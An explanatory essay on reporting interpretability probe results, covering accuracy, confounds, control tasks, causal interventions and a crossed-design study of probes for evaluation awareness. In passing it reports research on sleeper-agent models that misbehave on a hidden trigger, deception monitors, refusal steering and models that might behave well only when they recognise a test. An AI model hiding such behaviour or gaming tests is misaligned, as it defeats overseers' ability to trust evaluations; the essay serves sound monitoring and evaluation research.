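# Reporting interpretability probe results: training accuracy, confounds and robustness

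## What is a probe, and what does its accuracy measure?

In machine learning, a probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger neural network to predict some property of the network's input or behaviour, such as a word's part of speech, the truth of a statement, or whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. Training the probe does not change the network. Probes belong to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and are among the tools in that field that need the least compute, because the network computes the activations anyway and the probe adds only a little arithmetic.

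Researchers usually report a probe's results as a single number, such as 98% accuracy at detecting deception. How much we can conclude from that number depends on how they built the probe, which examples they scored it on, and what they claim. A probe can score 98% whether it works on almost any new text or only on one dataset.

### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers), called an activation, for every token. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so a 50-token prompt produces 1,600 activations. Most probes read a single layer, and their accuracy depends on which one. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares four kinds of probe on true and false statements and reports that accuracy peaks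 in the middle layers for every model and dataset it covers.

A probe that classifies whole texts must also reduce many tokens to one score, a step called pooling. The simplest option is to read only one token. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, read the punctuation mark that ends each statement, because they had found that swapping activations around that position between two runs of a model changed whether the model labelled the statement true or false. Another option is to average over all tokens, as *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) does. Averaging can dilute the evidence in long inputs. If ten tokens in a document of 10,000 carry the evidence, they make up a thousandth of the mean. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, therefore also try probes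 that keep only the highest-scoring tokens, which avoids the dilution but lets a few stray tokens decide the result.

### Logistic regression and the difference of means

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation x by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias:

s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here d is the length of the activation. A score above zero counts as "property present" and a score below zero as "absent". To build the probe, researchers choose w and b, mostly in one of two ways.

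Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and searches for the weights that give the correct labels the highest probability over the training examples. The difference of class means needs no search. The researcher averages the activations in each class and sets w to the positive average minus the negative average. When the classes are the same size, a natural choice is the b that gives the point halfway between the averages a score of zero.

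The two methods can disagree sharply. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and a researcher had two true statements at (2, 1) and (5, 4) and two false ones at (0, 1) and (3, 4). The true statements average (3.5, 2.5) and the false ones (1.5, 2.5), so the difference of means is (2, 0) and the score is 2x₁ − 5. The true statements score −1 and 5, and the false ones −5 and 1. A positive score counts as "true", so this probe misclassifies one statement of each kind and has a training accuracy of 50%. Logistic regression finds a direction proportional to (1, −1). Its score, up to scale, is x₁ − x₂, which is 1 for both true statements and −1 for both false ones, so its training accuracy is 100%.

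In the example, the difference of means recovers the direction along which truth varies, since moving from a false statement to its true counterpart shifts the activation by exactly (2, 0). Logistic regression finds a different direction because another feature spreads the points along the diagonal, and it tilts its weights to cancel that feature out. Marks and Tegmark describe this situation in general terms and show how to add the tilt to the difference of means, by multiplying it by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix. The tilt helps to classify more data of the same kind, but it distorts the estimate of the direction along which the property varies.

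On real activations the gap in accuracy is usually much smaller than in the toy case. Marks and Tegmark found that the difference of means generalised about as well as logistic regression on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-2, but less well on the 7-billion version. Some researchers replace the linear score with a small neural network, which can pick up patterns that no weighted sum can. The extra capacity does not always help. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, the neural-network probes did worse than the linear ones. It also makes success harder to interpret, because a sufficiently flexible probe may itself be computing the property, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

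### Accuracy on which examples?

Training accuracy is a probe's share of correct answers on the examples used to fit it. An in-distribution test uses unseen examples from the same source. A test under distribution shift uses examples that differ from the training data in a way the researcher can name. Performance in use is how well the probe does on inputs that nobody selected for an experiment.

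Marks and Tegmark used small datasets, each with its own template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]." They trained each probe on a random 80% of one dataset and used the remaining 20%, which contained new statements in the same template, as the in-distribution test. They then tested the probe on the other datasets, which contained negated sentences, Spanish vocabulary or comparisons of numbers. Probes trained only on number comparisons ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") scored above 95% on Spanish vocabulary in the two larger models. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did well on datasets where true statements tended to be more likely than false ones, but worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tended to be less likely. A probe's accuracy can therefore differ from one shift to another, and an average over several shifts can hide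 a failure.

Papers often use two other practices, both of which draw all their data from the same distribution. The first is a validation set, which is data that the researcher holds back to choose among candidate probes. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes training one probe for each combination of layer and token position, choosing one on validation data, and evaluating it once on a separate test set. The second is five-fold cross-validation, in which the researcher splits the data into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served once as test data. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* uses this method. It tests every example, but all the examples still come from one source.

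### Why training accuracy is weak evidence

A linear probe can often reach 100% training accuracy even when the labels are random. Suppose each of n training examples has a label y of +1 or −1, assigned by coin flip. The probe fits them all if w·x + b = y for every example, which gives n linear equations in d + 1 unknowns (the d weights and the bias). If n ≤ d + 1 and the points are in general position, these equations have a solution for any labels. General position here means that no point lies in the flat subspace that the others span. For three points in a plane, it means that they do not share a line.

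A linear probe on activations of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 parameters, counting the bias. If it is trained on only 1,000 examples, it can fit even coin-flip labels perfectly. On new examples with new coin-flip labels, the same probe would get about half right.

The guarantee covers every possible labelling only up to d + 1 points. In two dimensions, for example, no straight line can separate the labels of four points at the corners of a square if only diagonally opposite corners share a label. But in high dimensions, random labels are almost certain to remain separable until the number of points approaches 2(d + 1), which is 8,194 in the example above. Many probing datasets are smaller than that. *Before the Choice* (2026) reports a probe with 2,625 training examples in a space of 5,376 dimensions, and discusses overfitting as a limitation. Too little data can also hide a signal. In a later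 variant of that experiment, the score on one control check rose from 0.394 to 0.621 and then 0.752 as the training set grew from roughly 218 examples to 421 and then 852.

In practice, probes do not always fit their training data perfectly. Researchers commonly add regularisation, a penalty on large weights, which can prevent a perfect fit. Real activations also may not be in general position, and if two examples have identical activations but opposite labels, no probe can classify both correctly.

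A perfect training score does not count against a probe either. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a set of photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random ones. One network reached 100% training accuracy both times, so its training score could not be used to tell the two cases apart. Its test accuracy was between 86% and 89% with the true labels, depending on the training settings, and 9.78% with the random ones, about the 10% expected from guessing.

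In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained small neural networks as probes to predict the correct output token from a language model's activations, on tasks such as giving the antonym of a word. In 591 cases, the probe's top ten predictions included the correct token for at least 95% of the training examples. Of these probes, 165 did so for at least half of the test examples, and the other 426 (72%) did so for fewer than one in ten. The probes were flexible, with 1,024 hidden units, and the tasks had at most 95 distinct word pairs, so conditions were close to ideal for memorisation. A linear probe with two classes and plenty of data should generalise better, so the 72% failure rate is not an estimate for probes in general.

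An easy safeguard is to retrain the probe with shuffled labels, as *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does, and check that the test score falls to chance. Control tasks develop this idea into a baseline by running the same procedure on random labels.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Accuracy also combines two kinds of mistake into one figure. In an invented example, a probe scores four harmful prompts at 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.35, and five harmless prompts at 0.70, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. To act on these scores, the operator has to pick a threshold, the score above which the probe flags a prompt. The false negative rate is the share of harmful prompts that the probe misses at that threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags.

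| Threshold | False negative rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 7 of 9 (78%) |
| 0.50 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 7 of 9 (78%) |
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 7 of 9 (78%) |

All three settings have the same accuracy, but one detects every harmful prompt and another misses half of them. Accuracy also depends on the proportion of prompts that are harmful. If one prompt in a hundred is harmful, a probe that labels every prompt harmless is 99% accurate.

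Many papers report the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which does not depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. The harmful prompts at 0.95 and 0.80 outscore all five harmless ones, the prompt at 0.60 outscores four, and the prompt at 0.35 outscores three. The harmful prompt therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85.

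The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount. Suppose a new kind of input adds 0.25 to every score. The AUROC remains 0.85, but with the threshold still at 0.50, the probe now flags three of the five harmless prompts instead of one. The AUROC is enough to judge how well a probe ranks examples, but anyone who relies on the probe's flags needs the two error rates at the threshold in use.

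### From describing layers to monitoring models

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced probes under that name to study image classifiers, and compared them to thermometers that take readings at many places at once. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probes' validation error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last of sixteen, dropping at almost every block. This showed that the network's layers make the classes steadily easier to separate with a linear classifier. For that purpose, the comparison between layers mattered more than the exact error of any one probe. Alain and Bengio still cautioned that a probe with too many input features might overfit, which would make its readings meaningless.

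Over the next few years, Barez and colleagues recount, researchers used probes to catalogue what language models encode, including syntactic categories and sentence length. Later work turned to properties relevant to safety. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave badly only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular year. The detector was a difference of means between a few prompts in which the assistant answers "yes" or "no" to a question like "Are you doing something dangerous?". It distinguished triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, although its training data included neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. By 2026 probes had also reached commercial products, and Google now runs some on its Gemini models to catch misuse.

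This change of purpose also changed the object of measurement from a layer to a single prompt. Alain and Bengio drew conclusions from thousands of images, so one misclassified image mattered little, whereas a monitor has to reach a decision about each user's prompt individually.

### What one score may be taken to support

Suppose that a paper reports a deception probe with 98% accuracy on held-out examples. Readers may take at least five different claims from it:

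- The two labelled sets are separable. Training accuracy supports this for the examples in hand, and an in-distribution test extends it to further examples from the same source. This is the claim that the property is decodable from the activations.
- The probe tracks deception itself. The alternative is that it reads a confound, a feature such as topic or sentence length that goes along with the label in this dataset. Telling them apart takes examples in which the feature and the label diverge.
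- The probe holds up on new inputs. This takes tests under shifts that the researchers name, and the claim reaches no further than those shifts.
- The probe works as a monitor. This takes both error rates at a fixed threshold, on inputs like those that it will meet in use.
- The model uses the information that the probe reads. No accuracy figure can settle this. It takes an intervention, in which researchers change the activation and observe whether the model's output changes.

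Establishing one of these claims does not establish the ones before it. A monitor can be useful even if the model ignores the information that the probe detects. Barez and colleagues defend the sleeper-agent detector on this ground, arguing that it can flag a danger as long as the information is present. A probe may also detect information that the model does rely on and still raise too many false alarms to be deployed.

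*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Bürger and colleagues (2024), who trained linear classifiers on true and false statements and found that the middle layers of small models such as Llama-3-8B were the most predictive. The summary concludes that the model determines whether a statement is true in its early to middle processing steps, even when its answer is wrong. The classifiers' accuracy supports only the weaker claim that true and false sentences are linearly separable at those layers. Interventions are needed to test whether the model works out truth there and whether its answer depends on the result.

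## Does a high score show that the model uses the property?

A probe can do well on unseen examples even if the model never uses the information the probe decodes. The probe may have learned to compute the property itself, or the later layers may not use information that is easy to decode from the activations. Researchers use baselines to check how much a probe could have learned by itself, and interventions to check whether the model's output depends on the information the probe decodes.

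### Control tasks

In part-of-speech tagging, a probe can learn the labels itself, even if the model hasn't computed them. The probe has to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, and many words nearly always have the same label. If the probe can identify the word "dog" from its activation, it can memorise that "dog" is a noun. It will then tag "dog" correctly in new sentences, even if the model has computed no grammatical information. An in-distribution test does not detect this, because the same words appear in the test sentences.

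Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far such memorisation can go. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, using English text with 45 part-of-speech tags, and built a control task in these steps:

1. For every distinct word in the text, draw one of the 45 tags at random, in proportion to how common the tags are.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence. "Dog" might be an adverb throughout.
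3. Train the same kind of probe, with the same settings, on these random tags, and score it on held-out sentences.
4. Subtract this score from the score on the real tags.

The result is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A control task is a stricter test than shuffling the labels example by example. Shuffling leaves any probe at chance on new examples, but a control task gives each word the same random label wherever it appears, so a probe that memorizes the labels will also get them right in new sentences.

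| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes scored almost the same on the real tags. But the large network also scored 92.8% on tags with no linguistic content, so its 97.3% on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points and more than tripled selectivity. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not help, although it was the most popular way to restrain such probes at the time.

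Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, and similar results in earlier papers suggested that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can more easily identify each word and look up its usual tag from the first layer because that layer is closer to the input words.

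When selectivity is low, we can't determine from accuracy alone whether the probe memorised the real tags or read grammar that the model had computed. The probe can learn the random tags only by memorising them, but it may not be memorising the real ones, so more than 4.5 points of the large network's score may be genuine.

Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), agree that probing needs baselines but argue that control tasks do not resemble language. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always gets the same label, so the best possible model for the task is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. Its method, which prompts the language model itself to produce the tags, reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 percentage points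 below its accuracy on real ones. Selectivity would have ranked it the worst method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had ranked it the best. The paper attributes this contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Activations usually preserve the identity of the word, which is all the control task requires.

It is less clear how to build a control task for a probe that classifies whole texts. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which probes models on formal tasks such as parity, gives each sequence the labels of another. On parity, the real probes were at least 99.97% accurate and the control probes between 49.8% and 50.2%, where guessing gives 50%. This shows that the real probes needed a link between activations and labels. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's design, it does not measure memorisation, because memorised labels do not help on new sequences. A deception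 dataset in which every statement is different has the same problem. For an informative control, the researcher would have to assign the random labels to something that recurs, such as the names in the statements.

### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure that also counts the effort needed to reach it. They imagine a sender who knows all the labels and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible, and can use a probe to do so. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit if the probe is undecided between two labels, about 0.014 bits if it gives the correct label 99%, and about 6.6 bits if it gives the correct label 1%. For n labels, the total is

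L = −[log₂ p(y₁|x₁) + log₂ p(y₂|x₂) + … + log₂ p(yₙ|xₙ)]

This leaves out the bits needed to send the probe itself, which the receiver also needs. One solution is to count the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, so that a complicated probe adds more to the total than a simple one. Another, called online coding, avoids sending the probe. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without any model, using log₂ K bits each for K classes. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on those labels and use them to encode the next portion, up to 0.2% of the data. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, roughly doubling the data each time, until they reach 100%. If the probe learns the pattern from a few examples, all later portions take few bits, whereas a probe that has to memorise each word separately still needs many bits for words it has not seen before.

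Voita and Titov applied online coding to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a neural-network probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for the real tags and 91.9% for the random ones. The code lengths differed much more, at 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. Compared with sending the labels without a model, the code was 53 times shorter for the real tags and 10 times shorter for the random ones.

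In the layer below, which holds ELMo's plain word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the code for the random tags was still much longer, at 302 kilobits against 173. The real tags were harder to predict accurately because a word has the same activation in every sentence at this layer, so no probe can get "love" right both as a noun and as a verb, while a word's random tag is always the same. The accuracy figures don't show how much more the probe had to learn to fit the random tags. Across ten probe settings at this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

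With this method, the researcher reports a number of bits instead of a percentage, and lower is better. Because this figure grows with the amount of data and the number of classes, the researcher also needs to report either the number of bits required without a model or the ratio between the two. However, the researcher does not have to search for a selective probe size.

Pimentel and colleagues instead ask how much information the activations contain about the property, regardless of the probe. The standard measure is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. A probe can recover at most this amount, so its result is a lower bound. The best-performing probe therefore gives the tightest bound, even if it is complex, contrary to the usual advice to keep probes simple.

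On this measure, the activations of a good language model would "contain" every property that one can work out from the text, including properties that the model has never computed. This is because a network computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain more information about a label than the text does, and if they preserve the whole text, they contain exactly as much. Pimentel and colleagues therefore compare the activations with a reduced version of them, produced by what they call a control function. A natural choice keeps only the identity of the word. The reported number is then the gain in bits over that baseline.

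I think of these as different quantities, not competing estimates of the same one. Accuracy measures how often a given probe is right, codelength measures how hard the labels were to learn, and information gain measures how much the activation adds to a baseline. All three concern decodability. Anyone claiming that a property is decodable should state the kind of probe and the amount of training data, because a probe with unlimited capacity and training data could decode almost anything in the text.

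### Information that the model does not need

Ravichander and colleagues found in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) that a probe can decode linguistic properties from a model even when the model's task does not require them. For example, a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another starts from word vectors that already distinguish "walks" from "walked". Unless training leads the model to discard this difference, a probe may still find the verb's tense several layers later, even if tense never affects the answer.

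Researchers can test whether a property affects the output by removing it from the activations or by pushing the activations in a chosen direction.

### Removing the property

Elazar and colleagues, in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), remove a property from a model's activations and measure how the model's behaviour changes. For a linear probe with weights w, the basic operation subtracts the part of the activation x that lies along w:

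x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w

Every activation then has the same score on that probe. As *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the method, a full test asks four things:

1. Can a probe decode the property in the first place?
2. Does the model predict words less well after the removal?
3. Is the loss greater than after removing the same amount of random information?
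4. Does performance come back when the researcher explicitly supplies the property again?

The comparison with random removal matters because almost any damage to the activations will reduce the model's performance somewhat. Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT, a language model from Google, and found that high probing performance does not mean that the model uses the property to predict words.

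It is hard to remove a property completely without removing other information too. Take the earlier example, with true statements at (2, 1) and (5, 4) and false ones at (0, 1) and (3, 4). Logistic regression found the direction (1, −1). Removing it moves the true statements to (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5) and the false ones to (0.5, 0.5) and (3.5, 3.5). The old probe can no longer tell them apart, but a new one with a cutoff at (1, 1) still gets three of the four right, so some of the information remains. Removing the remaining diagonal direction as well would remove the rest, but it would put every activation at (0, 0) and destroy the second feature too. Removing the difference of means, (2, 0), from the original activations works better. It moves both the true and the false statements to (0, 1) and (0, 4), which makes them impossible to tell apart and leaves the second feature intact.

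Elazar and colleagues repeatedly trained a probe and removed its direction, so their procedure can remove much more than the property. The 2025 follow-up instead uses mean projection, which removes the direction between the class means, or LEACE, another method for erasing a property from activations. Both are expected to remove the property more precisely.

These difficulties limit what a removal test can show. A larger drop in performance than random removal causes is evidence that the model depended on something in the removed directions, though it may have been another feature that shared them. If performance does not change, the model may still use the property. Barez and colleagues point out that the network may hold a second copy of the information or compute the same output another way. The full title of *Refit the Probe* also states that removing a single direction is not a test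 of necessity. Training a new probe after the removal at least shows whether the property is still decodable.

### Pushing the activations

In steering, researchers add a direction v, scaled by a strength α, to the activation, so that x′ = x + αv. The direction may come from a probe's weights or from a difference of class means. Barez and colleagues describe a well-known success by Arditi and colleagues (2024), who computed a direction by subtracting the average activation on prompts that a model answers from the average on prompts that it refuses. Moving activations along this direction strongly changed how often the model refused. The same direction served to measure refusal and to control it.

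If pushing the activation along the probe's direction changes the output as expected, the output depends on the activation in that direction under the conditions of the experiment. This does not show how the model normally produces the behaviour, because the push may affect several features at once or work through a pathway that the model does not ordinarily use. A failure is even harder to interpret, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, token position or strength.

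### The causal ladder

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort such evidence with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, known as the causal ladder. It has three rungs, called association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. They illustrate it with refusal:

| Rung | Question | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
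|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The layer represents or computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activation change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
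| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change to the activation would have caused refusal? | In this run, that change would have caused refusal | The same change would work on other prompts |

A probe shows that p(y|h) differs from p(y), meaning that the chance of refusal y depends on the observed activation h. An intervention concerns p(y|do(h = h′)), the chance of refusal when the researcher sets the activation to h′. These two probabilities can differ. Suppose that an early layer detects violent vocabulary, and that this both changes the activation in a later layer and triggers refusal by a separate route. A probe on the later layer will predict refusal well, but changing the activation there will not affect refusal.

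The line between intervention and counterfactual is more open to dispute. Joshi and colleagues hold that a counterfactual claim requires a model of what stays fixed while the activation changes, and that ordinary intervention experiments do not supply one. But a researcher can rerun a neural network on the same prompt with one activation changed, which is not possible with a patient who has already taken a drug. Counterfactual claims about a network's raw activations may therefore be easier to support than those in other sciences. The dispute matters little for probes, because their accuracy is evidence only of association.

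### How often do papers claim too much?

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how well the wording of 186 claims matched their evidence. The claims came from 50 interpretability papers published between 2021 and 2026. They assigned one rung to each claim's method and one to its wording. "Is decodable from" counted as association, "causally affects" as intervention, and "encodes", "represents" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. A claim had a gap if its wording was on a higher rung than its method.

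Claude Opus 4.5 read the papers, extracted the claims and assigned the rungs. The human researchers defined the rungs, reviewed the model's reasoning on five example papers and set up a check of 43 claims against the original papers, 84% of which needed no correction. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then independently classified all 186 claims. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.66 for the method and 0.56 for the wording. The wording score fell short of the 0.6 standard the researchers had set in advance.

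Of the 185 claims that could have a gap score, 99 (53.5%) had a gap. The share falls to 47.0% if the 12 claims whose gap rested only on conventional phrasing are reclassified. The uncertainty is wider than this range. In the independent round, the share ran from 34.4% for one annotating model to 65.6% for another, and it was 41.9% for Opus 4.5 itself with a fixed prompt. The result also depends heavily on how "encodes" is coded. The study's codebook puts it on the counterfactual rung, but the checklist for authors in the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. Under the checklist's reading, some of the gaps would disappear.

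The 23 claims with a gap of two rungs are the most relevant to probing. A gap that large is possible only when a claim has counterfactual wording but rests on a method that shows association. About 36 of the study's claims rest on such methods, which include probing, so nearly two thirds of those claims had the largest possible gap. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how a reader could interpret the wording, not what the researchers meant or whether their findings were sound. The study is therefore good evidence that the field uses words like "encodes" loosely, but not that its probes fail.

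### Probes that detect errors but do not correct them

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested detection and steering on the same models. They asked seven language models (117 million to 7 billion parameters) 500 trivia questions each, and trained linear probes to predict whether the model's answer would be wrong. The probes read the activations just before the answer began and at the next four token positions. For comparison, they computed a much simpler signal, the probability the model assigned to the tokens of its own answer, adjusted for length.

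| Model | Probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.671 | 0.752 |

The model's own confidence did better than the probes in five of the seven models, including every one with at least 410 million parameters. The largest difference in these results is 0.101, for Pythia-6.9B, although the paper's abstract gives 0.157 for that model. If anything, the comparison favours the probes, because each probe figure is the best of five token positions.

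For the steering test, Roy and colleagues took the difference between the mean activations for wrong and correct answers and added it to the activation just before the answer, at the layer where the probe worked best. They tried three strengths in each direction. None of these six settings corrected any of the answers that the seven models had originally got wrong.

This shows that steering along a direction that predicts errors does not necessarily correct them. It is weaker evidence that the models do not use the direction. The probes were mediocre, so the directions may have been poor estimates, and no steering can make a model produce a fact it never learned. A correction rate of exactly zero is also a little suspicious, because it held even when the researchers sampled the answers at random, which one would expect to turn a few wrong answers into right ones by chance. Steering may have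 garbled the output. Roy and colleagues say that they cannot distinguish between a direction that only correlates with errors and a badly calibrated intervention, and they limit their conclusion to this direct kind of steering.

### Is prediction enough for a monitor?

Barez and colleagues make the common argument that a monitor, such as the sleeper-agent detector, does not need causal evidence. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed the detector's near-perfect score to the large difference between activations on triggered and untriggered inputs, which made the two sets of activations separable along many directions. The detector's success is therefore weak evidence about which direction, if any, the model uses, but an operator who only wants a warning does not need to know.

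The reply is logically correct, since a claim about prediction needs only evidence about prediction. Joshi and colleagues single out the Gemini probing paper by Kramár and colleagues as a good example of language that matches the evidence, because it reports how probes perform and makes no claims about the model's mechanisms. But anyone who gives this reply also has to judge the probe against other predictors. In the hallucination study, the probes mostly performed worse than a signal that comes with every answer and takes no extra work to obtain.

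Unlike the confidence score, the probes can give a warning before the model has produced any tokens. That would be useful to a system that looks up a source or declines to answer when an error is likely. The evidence for this early warning is thin so far. Before the answer began, the probes' AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.66 in the four largest models. Roy and colleagues also report that in two models the probe did significantly better before the answer than four tokens into it, with p-values of 0.012 and 0.038. They write that the first result would remain significant after a Holm–Bonferroni correction for testing seven models. But that correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, so neither result remains significant.

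Causal evidence can still help a monitor's operator judge how long a probe's predictions will last. If a model needs certain information in order to deceive, it cannot easily lose that information and keep deceiving. But if the probe detects a by-product that the model does not need, further training could remove the by-product while the deception continued. Causal evidence is therefore a reason to expect one probe to last longer than another, but both still need testing, since Barez and colleagues note that steering directions can also fail on new inputs.

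A monitor only needs a deception probe to flag deceptive answers reliably on inputs like those it was tested on. This reliability does not show that the model knows it is lying, and it gives an operator no reason to expect that pushing activations in the opposite direction will make the model honest.

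## How can a probe score well by reading something else?

Training fits a probe to whatever separates the labelled examples, including confounds such as layout, length or vocabulary. An in-distribution test does not expose this, because the confound correlates with the label in the test examples too.

### A format detector that scores 95%

Suppose a researcher wants a probe to distinguish test prompts from ordinary requests, and collects 500 of each. The test prompts are 475 multiple-choice questions and 25 free-form ones, and the ordinary requests have the opposite split. Format matches the label in 950 of the 1,000 items, so a probe that reads only format scores 95%.

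The accuracy of a probe that reads only format always equals the share of items in which format and label agree. The table compares this probe with one that reads the property itself but makes random errors on 5% of items.

| Test set | Format and label agree | Probe that reads only format | Probe that reads the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Format independent of the label | 50% | 50% | 95% |
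| Association reversed | 5% | 5% | 95% |

A larger sample from the same source does not distinguish the two probes. The format probe's score would usually fall within about 4 points of 95% on 100 test items, and within about 0.4 points on 10,000. This makes the researcher more certain of the score but doesn't show where it comes from. Scoring the exceptions separately, meaning the items whose format and label disagree, would show that the format probe gets every one wrong, and a larger sample contains more of them (about 500 in 10,000). But if format and label always agree, as in some of the datasets below, there are no exceptions to score.

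A crossed design deliberately includes the exceptions. The researcher fills all four combinations of format and label, say with 250 items each, and reports the accuracy for each. A probe that reads only format scores 100% on multiple-choice tests and free-form requests, and 0% on free-form tests and multiple-choice requests. The average alone would hide this pattern, because random guessing would also score 50%. With separate figures, the researcher can also see partial reliance on format. A probe that scored 100% in the two usual combinations and 80% in the two unusual ones would be reading mostly the property, with some help from format.

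### Tests that look like tests

Several research groups have used probes to study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, safety tests would give misleading results. These probes are usually trained to separate benchmark questions from user chats, which differ in layout as well as in purpose.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built a crossed design to separate the two, using Llama-3.1-8B. It has four groups of prompts:

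- Benchmark-style tests, from three standard collections of exam and maths questions (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K).
- Conversational requests, which are opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats with ChatGPT.
- Benchmark-style requests, made by having another language model rewrite ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.
- Conversational tests, which are opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about dialogue.

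Devbunova trained one probe in the usual way, to distinguish benchmark-style tests from conversational requests, after matching the two groups for length. A second probe was trained on all four groups, which the study calls paired training. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as "evaluation" at layer 24.

| Prompts | Intended label | Usual training | Paired training |
|---|---|---|---|
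| Benchmark-style tests | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational tests | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Conversational requests | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Benchmark-style requests | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

If each group counts equally, the first probe is right 51% of the time, almost exactly what a pure format detector would score. The figure for benchmark-style requests was above 94% at every layer reported. Formal language does not explain this result, because when Devbunova had the requests rewritten in an academic tone but left them free-form, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation.

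The evidence that paired training fixed the problem is weaker. Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying concept, but the label still coincides with the source of the text. Every deployment prompt comes from ShareGPT and every evaluation prompt comes from a benchmark, so a probe that detected ShareGPT's subject matter could produce the same figures. The test prompts also came from the same four groups as the training prompts. The paired probe classified none of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation, although both collections were written to test whether models refuse harmful requests. Those prompts resemble user requests, so this result does not settle what the probe detects, but it does not support the idea that the probe detects tests in general. A better check would be to train the probe on some sources and test it on others, with both labels present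 in each source.

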